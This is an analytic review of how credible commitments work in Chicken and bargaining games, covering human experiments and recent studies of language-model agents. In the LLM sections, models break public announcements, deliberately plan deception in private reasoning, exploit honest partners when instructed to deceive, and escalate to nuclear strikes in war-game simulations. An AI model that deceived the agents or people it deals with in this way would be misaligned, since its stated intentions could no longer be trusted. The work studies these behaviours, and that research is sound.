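Suppose Alice phones Bob before they reach the road and tells him that she has thrown out her steering wheel. If she has, he should swerve. But she could say the same thing if she still had the wheel, so the call is cheap talk even when her commitment is real.

The economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is the usual source for three conditions that make a commitment credible. The committed side must communicate the committing act, the act must be hard to reverse, and the other side must understand what it means. Alice's call communicates the act, and Bob understands that a car without a steering wheel can't turn. But he can't check over the phone whether the wheel is gone, so he has to judge from what he knows about people who make such calls.

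If he believes an empty announcement, he swerves for a driver who was going to swerve herself, and gets 0 instead of +1. If he dismisses a binding one, he goes straight and gets −10 instead of −1. By the earlier calculation, he should swerve if more than 10% of the drivers who make this call go straight.

Bluffers can push the share of callers who are bound below 10%. Suppose that 5% of drivers are bound and always phone ahead, while the rest intend to swerve but sometimes make the same call. If 20% of the unbound drivers bluff, about 21% of callers are bound and Bob should swerve. If 80% of them bluff, only about 6% of callers are bound, and Bob should go straight even though he will crash into every bound driver he meets. It can therefore be reasonable to dismiss a binding commitment when many others are empty, so a bound driver needs evidence that a bluffer can't produce.

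### Messages in level-k theory

Standard game theory doesn't settle whether Bob will listen to a message in Chicken if sending it doesn't affect payoffs. Rational players might ignore such messages or use them to decide who swerves. Level-k theory makes a prediction, but only with an assumption about how the simplest players use language. Vincent Crawford took this approach in 2003 with games of hide-and-seek, where one player wins what the other loses, so a rational receiver has no reason to listen. He assumed that the receivers who reason the fewest steps ahead believe what they are told, which gives senders who reason further ahead a reason to lie.

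Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2010) applied the idea to games that include Chicken. Their level-0 player picks a move at random and announces it truthfully. Players at higher levels announce whatever gives them the highest payoff, but tell the truth if lying would gain them nothing.

Suppose only Alice can speak, and she must say either "straight" or "swerve". A level-1 Bob takes her for a truthful level-0 player, so he swerves if she says "straight" and goes straight if she says "swerve". A level-1 Alice thinks Bob will choose at random whatever she says, so with the payoffs used earlier she swerves, and says so. A level-2 Alice expects Bob to believe her, so she says "straight", goes straight and gets +1. A level-2 Bob expects to hear "swerve" from a level-1 Alice. If he hears "straight", he concludes she is level 0 and therefore truthful, so he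 swerves too.

In this model Bob follows the message at every level from 1 upwards, so a message works as well as throwing out the steering wheel. Without a message, a level-2 Bob would have gone straight. But the result depends on the players' slight preference for honesty. Ellingsen and Östling point out that messages would otherwise have no effect.

It also depends on only one driver speaking. If both announce their intentions at once, a level-2 driver says "straight" and goes straight whatever the other says, because it expects a level-1 rival to give way on hearing the message. Two level-2 drivers therefore crash after telling each other the truth. Neither thinks the other is lying, but each expects the other to change its mind. If one of them were actually bound to go straight and could convey this only in words, the other would dismiss the commitment.

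Alice never has to lie in the version of Chicken where only she speaks. Ellingsen and Östling show how a lie can pay in another game, where Alice again announces her move first:

| | Bob plays Y | Bob plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays W** | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Alice plays X** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Alice earns more from W whatever Bob does, so a Bob who knows that she is rational will play Y and ignore anything she says. But she would like him to play Z, his best reply to X, so at level 2 she says "X" and plays W. A level-1 Bob believes her. A level-2 Bob expected her to say "W", so he attributes the surprising message to a truthful level-0 player and believes it too. At either level, Bob plays Z and gets 0, when Y would have given him 2. Only a Bob at level 3 or higher recognises the bluff, and few people in the guessing games reasoned that far.

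Some evidence suggests that people can be fooled by this kind of bluff. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström had people play eight games in which one player could announce a move. Senders used messages to coordinate and to deceive. The messages changed receivers' beliefs and choices even in games that players could in principle solve without messages by ruling out moves a rational player would never make. Together, the cognitive hierarchy model and Nash equilibrium explained many of the results, but they explained the behaviour of sophisticated senders especially poorly.

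### Words and past actions

Duffy and Feltovich (2002), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared messages with a rival's previous move as evidence of what the rival would do. Groups of 20 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played ten rounds each of three games and met a new partner every round. In some sessions, one member of each pair announced a move before both chose. In others, one member saw what the partner had done in the previous round against someone else. A control group received no information. Players were not bound by their messages or past moves, but they could not fake a past move.

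The experiment drew on two tests that the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin proposed for whether a message deserves belief. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. In Chicken, Alice's message "straight" is self-committing, because she does best to go straight if Bob believes her and swerves. It isn't self-signalling, because she wants him to swerve even if she plans to swerve too.

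Messages pass both tests in Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each prefers a safe option if the other won't cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both. Duffy and Feltovich therefore expected messages to be most reliable in Stag Hunt. The table shows how often each signal matched the sender's next move.

| | Messages | Past moves |
|---|---|---|
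| Stag Hunt | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 62.8% | 71.7% |
| Chicken | 54.4% | 66.7% |

Messages predicted behaviour better than past moves in Stag Hunt and worse in the other two games. In Chicken they were little better than a coin toss. The receivers' behaviour in Chicken was stranger:

| What the receiver learned | Sender then went straight | Receiver swerved |
|---|---|---|
| Sender said "swerve" | 38% | 62% |
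| Sender said "straight" | 43% | 30% |
| Sender swerved last time | 22% | 60% |
| Sender went straight last time | 47% | 58% |

Receivers swerved about half as often after "straight" as after "swerve", which is the opposite of giving way. The difference was not statistically significant, as there were only four sessions. If the difference is real, disbelief can't fully explain it, because receivers who ignored the message should have behaved like the control group, who swerved 53% of the time. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that players cared about more than their earnings. They may have wanted to repay a friendly message and stand up to an aggressive one.

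The receivers also had little to lose by standing firm. A player got 80 points for going straight while the other swerved, 70 if both swerved, 50 for swerving alone and 40 for a crash. Going straight was therefore better unless the other player was at least 50% likely to do the same. Only 43% of the senders who said "straight" kept their word, so receivers who defied them could expect about 1.4 points more than if they had swerved. If a crash had scored −10, as in the example with Alice and Bob, a 43% chance of one would have made swerving much better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to threats of disaster.

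Past moves carried more information, but receivers hardly used it and swerved about as often whichever move they saw. Players in these sessions still swerved more often than the control group (63% against 54%) and earned more, perhaps because they knew a future partner might see their moves.

Two related experiments also suggest that track records work better than words alone. In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed receivers a message and the sender's previous move, and let some of them check whether the sender had lied to the last partner. Outcomes improved when the signals agreed and worsened when they conflicted. Bracht and Feltovich studied a game in which an investor decides whether to trust a partner with money. Letting the investor see the partner's previous decision substantially increased cooperation, while a message from the partner had little effect.

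### Do language models keep their word?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often nine models broke a promise they were told they had made. The prompt described a game, stated what the model had publicly announced, listed the other players' announcements and asked for the model's actual move. The six games included sharing a fishery and splitting a restaurant bill, and each was played once. The models broke 56.6% of the promises on average, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke promises more often when they could gain without harming the group (73% of such opportunities) than when doing so would harm the group (38%).

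When they broke a promise, most models did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking it. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and the researchers had written the promises, so a model may not treat a sentence about what it "announced" as its own promise. The study shows that a rival would be unwise to simply believe such announcements, though it didn't test whether rivals do.

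In a July study, *When Agents Lie*, the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models write their own announcements. They put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 into groups of five for ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements in turn, and each chose its move after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

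No model was consistently honest. In groups where every agent was the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in a bill-splitting game, but 15% in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who works least. Claude broke none in that game and 62% in one where somebody has to volunteer for an unpleasant task. Where deception was most common, agents had already written in their private plans that they would break their word in more than 90% of the cases where they did. However, the final prompt reminded each agent of its plan, which may have encouraged it to follow through.

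### One Llama at the table

The July study's most striking result comes from mixed groups splitting a restaurant bill. Five diners share the bill equally, and each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and gives $5 of enjoyment, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and gives $10. Switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment but only $1.20 to a diner's share of the bill, so each diner gains $3.80 by switching, whatever the others order. Yet each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one.

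A single Llama agent did badly in this game:

| The other four agents | Llama announces | Llama's average payoff | The others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | first | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | first | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | last | −0.10 | 2.67 |

Shi and colleagues explain this by how the agents interpret announcements. Llama acts as if announcements are binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude act as if announcements are not binding and order the expensive dish whatever anyone says. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, even though Llama saw after every round what the others had ordered. Shi and colleagues also argue that Llama lost more when it announced last because it had more misleading announcements to trust. But every agent saw all the announcements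 before ordering, so Llama learned nothing extra about what to order by announcing last.

The losses are clear, but the explanation for them is doubtful. An agent always earns $3.80 more by ordering the expensive dish, so believing that the others will order the cheap one is no reason to do the same. Llama would also have needed some tendency to reciprocate. Its trust in the GPT agents seemed low too. When it announced first, it rated them about 1.2 on average over the first five rounds, where 1 meant that an agent would definitely defect or lie.

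When Llama announced first, the Claude agents deceived in only 14% of cases. The payoffs imply that they almost always ordered the expensive dish, so they must usually have said that they would. The payoffs also imply that Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time, and it suffered one of its heaviest losses among these mostly honest rivals. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish. In groups made up only of Llama agents, nearly all of them ordered it in every round, usually after announcing the expensive one.

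The roles also changed with the make-up of the group. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 on average and the GPTs 1.53. If each model always interpreted announcements the same way, adding a second Llama should not have reversed the result.

### Believing an empty announcement

The game in the July study that most resembles Chicken gives better evidence about belief. Five agents decide whether to go to a bar. An agent that goes gets 10 if at most two go and −5 if more do, while an agent that stays at home gets 0. Each agent therefore wants to go while the others stay at home. Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed at home. A rival that believed four such announcements would stay at home too, while one that dismissed them could go and get 10.

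A lone Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7.40 a round when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last. A lone GPT agent earned only 1.30 when it announced first and 3.30 when it announced last. Since the Llamas hardly ever went to the bar, these averages imply that Claude went about three-quarters of the time or more, and GPT a third of the time or less. GPT behaved as if the announcements might be binding, although it had ignored them when splitting the bill. GPT may also have stayed away out of caution, but it did not avoid the bar in general, since groups of five GPT agents often overcrowded it.

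Shi and colleagues call the payoff gaps in the bar game minimal, but in their full results the lone Claude agent earned over 7 more per round than the Llamas. Their measure of "compliance" is also misleading here, because in a game like Chicken an agent that believes another's "I am going" should do the opposite. The measure counts how often an agent's move matches what another announced, so Claude scored as highly compliant for going to the bar when the Llamas had said they would.

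Comparing the same agents with and without messages gives clearer evidence that empty promises can work. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told some copies of a small model, Gemma-3-12B, to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and told other copies to deceive for their own benefit. In one game, four agents could either harvest apples for themselves or do the cleaning that maintained the shared supply. A single deceptive agent among three well-meaning ones earned 3.76 per round when the agents could not exchange messages and 7.13 when they could. The other agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each.

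In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, but gained much less from them than in the cleaning task. Their partners could respond by refusing to cooperate, whereas an agent that stopped cleaning in response also hurt the honest members of its group. Agents may keep rewarding an empty promise even after they stop believing it, because they have no good way to punish the agent that made it.

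### Dismissing a binding one

All of these experiments used non-binding announcements, so they can only test whether a player wrongly believes one. An agent that ignored every announcement would often have done well, but we don't know whether it would also ignore a rival who could no longer change course. In Chicken, ignoring such a rival is a worse mistake than believing an empty announcement.

Agents can learn to make more truthful announcements. When Claude and GPT agents split a bill, about 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. However, they had nothing left to gain by lying. They could also see one another's records, whereas a bound driver who meets a stranger once has no record to show.

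To measure both mistakes, an experimenter could make only some announcements binding and give the receiver imperfect evidence about which ones are. If the rules stated that a commitment was binding, the experiment would test only whether the receiver gives way. The experimenter could also vary how many of the unbound senders bluff. As bluffing spreads, a receiver who weighs the evidence well should trust words less, but still swerve when it can see that the steering wheel is gone.

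## Do rivals who believe a commitment give way?

Economists can study yielding on its own by having a computer enforce a commitment and show it to the other player, who then has little reason to miss or doubt it. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) did this in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* with 288 students in Jena, who bargained in pairs over 12 euros.

The students played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In the plain version, the responder set the lowest offer she would accept, and the proposer made an offer without seeing it. In the second version, the responder first committed to a minimum, which the proposer saw, and the computer blocked any lower offer. In the third, both players committed to minimums at the same time, then saw each other's and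 bargained over what was left.

If Alice is the responder and commits to 9 euros, Bob does better by giving way, because he keeps 3 euros if he offers her 9 and gets only 2 if he offers less. If she demands 10, he gets 2 euros with or without a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen assumed that an indifferent proposer makes the deal, so they predicted that responders would demand 10.

No responder gave way. With experience, about 80% of responders in the second version demanded 5 or 6. The reported average demand across both commitment versions is about 6.4, but the raw average was probably closer to 6, because the estimation method treats a demand for 6 as anything from 6 to just under 7.

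Each student played 16 rounds, with a new opponent every time. These are the estimated payoffs in the last round, in euros:

| | Responder | Proposer |
|---|---|---|
| No visible commitment | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Responder commits | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Both commit | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Letting responders commit raised their payoff by more than 2 euros and cost the proposers almost nothing, because fewer bargains failed. By the end, pairs were 21 percentage points more likely to agree when the responder could commit than in the plain game, and 26 points more likely when both could. One likely reason is that the proposer no longer had to guess what the responder would accept.

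Responders used their power at least as fully as proposers in the plain game did, judging by how much each side tried to gain from a deal, though both stopped far short of the prediction. A proposer gets 2 of the 12 euros even without a deal, so a deal adds only 10. Proposers in the plain game offered about 40% of the 12 euros on average and kept about 7.20, which is 5.20 more than they would get without a deal. A responder who demanded 6 was asking for 6 of the same 10 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen describe the responders as less aggressive than these proposers, most of whom tried to keep more than half of the money, but it is fairer to leave out the 2 euros that a proposer gets anyway.

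Responders may have held back because they expected larger demands to fail. Demanding 7 earns more on average than demanding 6 only if proposers accept it at least 86% as often. The paper doesn't report acceptance rates for each size of demand, so we can't tell whether responders judged this well. Some of them may also have wanted an equal split for its own sake.

The version in which both players commit is the closest to a commitment race. A proposer can't gain by committing, because she can wait, see the responder's demand and keep everything above it. Most proposers committed anyway, usually to half. By the last rounds almost every commitment on either side was 5 or 6, and very few were incompatible. This is mildly encouraging, but the players had 16 rounds to learn, and an equal split was an obvious pair of compatible demands. Chicken has no such pair, because if either driver commits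 to swerving, the other does better by going straight.

### Refusing on purpose

A proposer who turns down a binding demand for 7 euros gets 2 euros instead of 5. He may have understood this and accepted the loss so that the responder would lose 7. He may also have misunderstood the game, although the students had to answer control questions correctly before they could start, and the demand was on the screen.

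Chlaß and Miettinen show how this could work with a simple model of reciprocity, adapted from Cox and colleagues. If the responder leaves the proposer with less than half of the money, he becomes spiteful and values an outcome at his own payoff minus a fraction *θ* of hers. A demand for 7 is then worth 5 − 7*θ* to him, while refusing is worth 2 because he gets 2 and she gets nothing. If *θ* is 2/3, the demand is worth about 0.3, so he refuses. He accepts a demand for 6 because it leaves him with half and provokes no spite. If *θ* is 1/4, he would accept demands up to 8.

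They find that a *θ* of 2/3 fits the data quite well. With this value, the model also predicts that a proposer in the plain game can keep 8 euros before the responder refuses. That is 6 euros more than he gets without a deal, the same gain as a responder who demands 6. The model can therefore explain why neither side took everything.

A second possible motive is a concern that both players should have similar freedom to choose. A high commitment removes most of the proposer's options, so he may feel less obliged to be generous. In a questionnaire after the game, the students judged several kinds of moral argument. When only the responder could commit, proposers who favoured arguments about equal rights kept less for themselves, but this generosity shrank as the demand rose and was gone at about 6. The results fit both motives and don't show which one mattered more.

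Misunderstanding or inexperience probably played a part too. When only the responder could commit, the agreement rate rose by about one percentage point per round, although roughly a fifth of demands stayed above 6. Proposers seem to have learned to accept some demands they would have refused at first, which a fixed dislike of unfairness wouldn't explain.

Spite that can block a deal in this game may be too weak to cause a crash in Chicken. Suppose Alice has visibly locked in "straight" and Bob's *θ* is 2/3. Swerving gives him −1 and Alice +1, which he values at about −1.7. Crashing gives them −10 each, which he values at about −3.3 because he takes some satisfaction in her loss. So he swerves, and would crash only if *θ* were above 9/11 (about 0.82). Bob gives up 9 by refusing to swerve, while the proposer gives up only 3 by turning down a demand for 7. This calculation doesn't apply to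 agents that have already bound themselves to punish bullies, like the AIs in Kokotajlo's example.

People also seem to distinguish commitments that bind from those that don't. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make backing down pointless. But when responders could learn the proposer's commitment before making their own, the information didn't change what they chose.

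### Models told that the other side will swerve

Language models can reply sensibly to a commitment and still crash in a game of Chicken if both sides receive the same news. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,535 stories about risks from AI, 379 of which have the structure of Chicken. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories, each of which describes a dispute from both sides without game-theory terms. Each side has a safe option (swerving) and an aggressive one (going straight). One copy of the model reads one side's account and recommends an action, a second copy does the same for the other side in a separate conversation, and the two answers determine the outcome.

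Across 15 models, both sides swerved in 77% of the Chicken stories. Cobben and colleagues then tested six models with added text meant to help the two sides cooperate. In one version, they told the model that the other party had sent a private message saying it intended to take a certain action. In another, they told it that the other party had signed a binding legal agreement to take that action, with independent monitoring and large penalties. They chose whichever action would produce the best joint outcome by a standard welfare formula. In Chicken, this nearly always meant telling each side that the other would swerve.

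Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. A crash requires both sides to go straight, so each side went straight in at least 38% of the contract cases.

For a player who cares only about its own payoff, going straight is the correct one-step reply to a driver who is certain to swerve. The models that went straight gave that reply, and they crashed because the other copy had read the same text and also went straight. The contract existed only in the prompt. Nothing held either copy to it, and no prompt in this version told a model that it had signed a contract itself. If the contracts had been real, both copies would have had to swerve and neither would have crashed.

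Considering whether the other side had been told the same thing would have helped the models only if they also treated the prompt as possibly false. If Bob is truly bound to swerve, he will swerve whatever he has heard about Alice. If he has only sent a message saying he will swerve, he can still change his mind, so it would matter if someone had told him that Alice was going to swerve. But Alice hadn't sent him any message, so she could have foreseen the crash only by suspecting that someone else was making promises on her behalf. Deeper strategic reasoning about the situation as described wouldn't have revealed this.

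The results suggest that at least some of these models notice a statement about a rival's commitment and act on it. They went straight more often after reading about a contract than after a message, as they should if they thought a contract more reliable. But the wording also differed in other ways, and the basic message said that the promised action reflected the other party's values, which may have made the models more inclined to reciprocate. Cobben and colleagues averaged over four wordings of each intervention, some with explicitly moral language.

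Another intervention told each model that both parties had signed a contract and that it would be penalised if it didn't swerve. The paper doesn't report that this increased crashes, even though it was also only text. Models seem to be more careful when told that they are bound themselves, but being told only that a rival must swerve gives them an opportunity to drive straight.

But none of this tests whether a model gives way, because a driver who promises to swerve is the one giving way. A model that goes straight when its rival promises to swerve may well swerve when its rival has locked in "straight", since each move is the best reply to the rival's. It might refuse, though, as some people do when they think a demand is unfair.

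### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Models hardly ever chose to concede in a simulation with real pressure to back down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose a signal, which publicly stated what it intended to do, and an action. Both came from a list of 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to a strategic nuclear attack. Because the signal and the action could differ, Payne could measure how often each model bluffed and whether its rivals noticed.

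The models noticed their rivals' commitments to some extent. Each model saw its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns and rated the rival's credibility. It judged whether the rival's signals had matched its recent actions, and whether the rival showed what Payne calls resolve, meaning that it followed through on its longer-term aims.

| Model being rated | Actions that matched its signal | Rivals rated its signals highly credible | Rivals rated its resolve highly credible |
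|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 26% |

The ratings followed the overall record well but didn't reflect an important pattern in Claude's behaviour. Claude's mild actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but in the middle of the scale, where it began to use nuclear threats, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. Its rivals could see this in the record but didn't adapt.

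Rivals rarely backed down after threats. They de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of actual nuclear strikes or the most extreme threats. They more often counter-escalated. Payne's shorter account for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25% figure to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, but in the full paper it also covers milder steps, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Neither account reports how often rivals de-escalated after ordinary actions, so we can't tell whether the threats made them more or less likely to do so.

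No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of choices. Payne concludes that the models sometimes reduced the violence but never accommodated the rival or withdrew.

This overstates how stubborn the models were in practice. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, so a model could give ground without choosing anything labelled a concession. GPT-5.2 did this in the games without a deadline, mostly avoiding escalation even as it lost territory. It lost all four of its games against the other models, which had learned that it was restrained and took advantage. Once a deadline made defeat imminent, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games.

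In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's rivals behaved much like the models that read about a contract in GT-HarmBench. They believed the other side would give way, so they pressed on. This worked while GPT-5.2 stayed restrained, but its restraint was only a habit. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional attack on the final turn because it thought GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out nuclear war.

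### Did the models believe the threats and refuse?

Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that they believed a rival's commitment but still refused to give way. In one game between two copies of Claude, one copy recognised that its rival had begun nuclear posturing and that any further escalation could be catastrophic. It then ordered a large nuclear escalation, reasoning that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

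But according to the scenario given to the leader of the declining power, backing down would set off challenges around the world. In other scenarios, defeat meant the end of the regime, or the side that hesitated would face annihilation. If Bob believes that swerving is as bad as crashing, it is reasonable for him to go straight even against a driver with no steering wheel. The models may therefore have refused to concede because of the payoffs described in the prompts, not because of a general unwillingness to yield.

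The game's rules also rewarded escalation. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and a large enough lead won the game. In Chicken, by contrast, both drivers want to avoid the crash more than to win. Payne's prompts described the horrors of nuclear war, but a model that treated the simulation as a contest to win had little reason to make a concession.

Payne suggests that belief in a rival's threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each copy rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear part of the scale by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, and the two games involved different models, so they are weak evidence that credibility speeds up conflict.

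The simulation also had no binding commitments, only announcements. Both sides chose their actions at the same time. Payne describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but under the detailed rules the rival saw a signal only on the next turn, along with the action. A signal about the current move therefore always arrived too late to affect the rival's move that turn. A model could still respond to a rival's reputation or earlier threats, but neither was a sure guide to what the rival would do next.

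These results are therefore better evidence about reputation and bluffing than about whether rivals give way. They are also specific to three models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones. GPT-5.2's behaviour also shows how much a single feature of the scenario can matter.

### A test with a commitment that binds

A clean test would put a language model in Bob's position against a rival, Alice, who is locked into going straight. Software should play Alice and go straight every time she has locked in, so that the prompt is true. The experimenter should tell only Bob about the lock-in. If a second model is also told that Bob is locked in, the result will again reflect two contradictory stories.

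Comparing Bob's choices with and without the lock-in is informative only if he often goes straight without it, and many models don't when they play him. In GT-HarmBench, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both swerved in 97% of the Chicken stories, so a commitment could hardly have made them swerve more often. Two copies of Qwen3 8B both swerved in only 27%, so a commitment could have had a much larger effect on them.

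Changing the payoffs would help as well. If each driver loses 2 in a crash instead of 10, Bob should go straight whenever he thinks Alice is less than 50% likely to do the same, so more models would probably take the risk. But a spiteful Bob also loses less by refusing to give way. A Bob whose *θ* is 2/3 would crash into a locked-in Alice if he would lose 2, but swerve if he would lose more than 5. So the experimenter should try both mild and severe crashes.

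To find out why a model goes straight, the experimenter could ask a separate copy, given the same prompt, what Alice will do. The question should go to a copy because Sohail and colleagues found that asking for a prediction changes how some models play. The experimenter could also vary whether Alice locks the steering herself to gain an advantage or a random fault locks it. Bob's best reply is the same in both cases, but he has less reason to resent a fault.

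For a model that usually goes straight when there is no lock-in, the likely patterns are:

| How the model handles the lock-in | What it predicts Alice will do | If a fault locked the steering | If Alice locked it on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice or believe it | may swerve | goes straight | goes straight |
| Believes it but chooses a poor reply | go straight | goes straight | goes straight |
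| Believes it but refuses to reward a threat | go straight | swerves | goes straight |
| Believes it and yields | go straight | swerves | swerves |

Real models would show these patterns only as tendencies, so the experimenter would need many trials with differently worded prompts. The prompts should state what each outcome is worth without adding that backing down would be humiliating or fatal. Otherwise, a model that goes straight may just be following the values in its instructions, as Payne's leaders may have been.

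## Can failing to notice a commitment be an advantage?

Once Alice has locked in and can't swerve, driving straight at her is a terrible choice for Bob. But if she had known beforehand that he would do it, she would have had no reason to lock in. Thomas Schelling made this point about threats in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat can't influence someone who can't receive it, so Bob may be safer if others know that he can't.

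Bob might fail to respond to Alice's commitment for several reasons. He may be unable to notice it, as on a dark road. He may choose not to look, for example by covering his windscreen. Or he may see that Alice's wheel is gone and go straight anyway, because something makes him refuse to swerve. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum post about the book, gives the example of a penalty for paying blackmail. If the penalty is severe and certain enough, the victim does better by refusing to pay, and a blackmailer who knows about the penalty has no reason to try.

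A driver who can't see or won't look misses useful information as well as threats. If a random fault locks Alice's steering, he crashes into her even though she wasn't trying to gain anything. A driver who sees but refuses to reward threats can still swerve in that case. But he has to tell faults from threats, and Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because they defined bullying slightly differently.

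Blindness alone doesn't win a game of Chicken either. If Alice knows that Bob can't see whether she has locked in, locking in is no better for her than going straight, so they are playing ordinary Chicken. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each goes straight one time in ten and gets −0.1 on average, which is much better for Bob than the −1 he gets by swerving for a locked-in car. But ordinary Chicken also has an equilibrium in which Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, and if both drivers expect that one, Bob gains nothing from being blind.

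### Choosing not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people would deliberately avoid seeing a rival's move. They had 254 people in Copenhagen bargain in pairs over 100 points. In each pair, one player (Alice) demanded a number of points, and then the other (Bob) did. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing. If Bob can see Alice's demand, he earns the most by taking whatever she leaves, so in theory she should ask for 99 or 100. If he can't see it, she can't pressure him this way, and an equal split is the obvious choice for both.

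In two versions of the game, before Alice made her demand, Bob decided whether he would see it, and he couldn't change his mind. The computer showed Alice his decision in one of these versions but not in the other. In a third version, Bob decided after Alice had made her demand, and she didn't learn his decision. In a fourth, he always saw the demand. Each person played one version for 15 rounds, always in the same role but with randomly chosen partners.

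In theory, Bob should refuse to look only if Alice will know that he has refused. When Alice knew, people learned to refuse slowly. The share who refused rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round, from under 40% at the start to over 85% towards the end, and averaged 71%. When Alice didn't know, most people chose correctly from the beginning, and only 18% refused on average.

*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier account of the experiment, suggests that people start out assuming information is good, because it usually is in everyday decisions. The participants seem to have unlearned this partly through experience. The more a Bob had earned on average in rounds when he didn't look, the more likely he was to choose not to look in later rounds.

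These are the Bobs' average earnings in points:

| | Bob looked | Bob didn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Alice knew his decision | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Alice didn't know his decision | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| Bob decided after her demand | 34.6 | 25.9 |
| Bob always saw her demand | 34.6 | not possible |

Alice asked for exactly 50 points about 90% of the time when she knew that Bob wouldn't look at her demand, and for 63 on average when she knew that he would. The Bobs who chose to look may have differed from those who didn't, so comparing whole versions of the game is safer. Bobs who could publicly refuse to look earned about 42 points a round overall, compared with 34.6 for Bobs who always saw the demand.

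Alice lost surprisingly little when Bob didn't look at her demand. She earned about 46 points whether or not he looked, and 49 in the version where he always saw it. Greedy demands often failed because many Bobs who saw one asked for more than was left, which destroyed the deal. When Bob always saw the demand, about 22% of Bobs did this if Alice asked for 65, and 70% if she asked for 80. By not looking, Bobs could get an equal share without these refusals. They may find it harder to protect themselves this way in Chicken, which has no equal split for the players to settle on.

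### When the other side doesn't know

Refusing to look helped Bob only when Alice knew about it. When she didn't know, she asked for about 60 points and Bob, who hadn't looked, asked for 49, so both often got nothing.

Refusing to look is therefore a commitment too, and it works only if Alice recognises it. She has to notice that Bob isn't looking, believe that he can't peek, and respond by not locking in. In Copenhagen, the computer told her about his refusal and enforced it. In a commitment race, she also has to learn of his refusal before she locks in. An agent that overlooks commitments because of a quirk in its training gets no protection from the quirk unless its rivals know or suspect that it has it.

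*Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents* (2016) shows how even small costs can undermine this kind of protection. In its model, a leader moves first and a responder replies. The responder may be committed to refusing bad offers and can pay a small cost to make that commitment visible. The leader can pay a small cost to see it. If all responders were visibly committed, leaders could assume so and avoid the cost of looking. Responders would then gain nothing from making their commitment visible, and they would do better to accept bad offers.

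If all leaders are alike and all responders are alike, the only stable outcome is that leaders don't look at responders' reasoning, and responders hide it and accept whatever is best for them at the time. A mixed population can also persist, but the shares of leaders who look and of responders who are visibly committed rise and fall in cycles.

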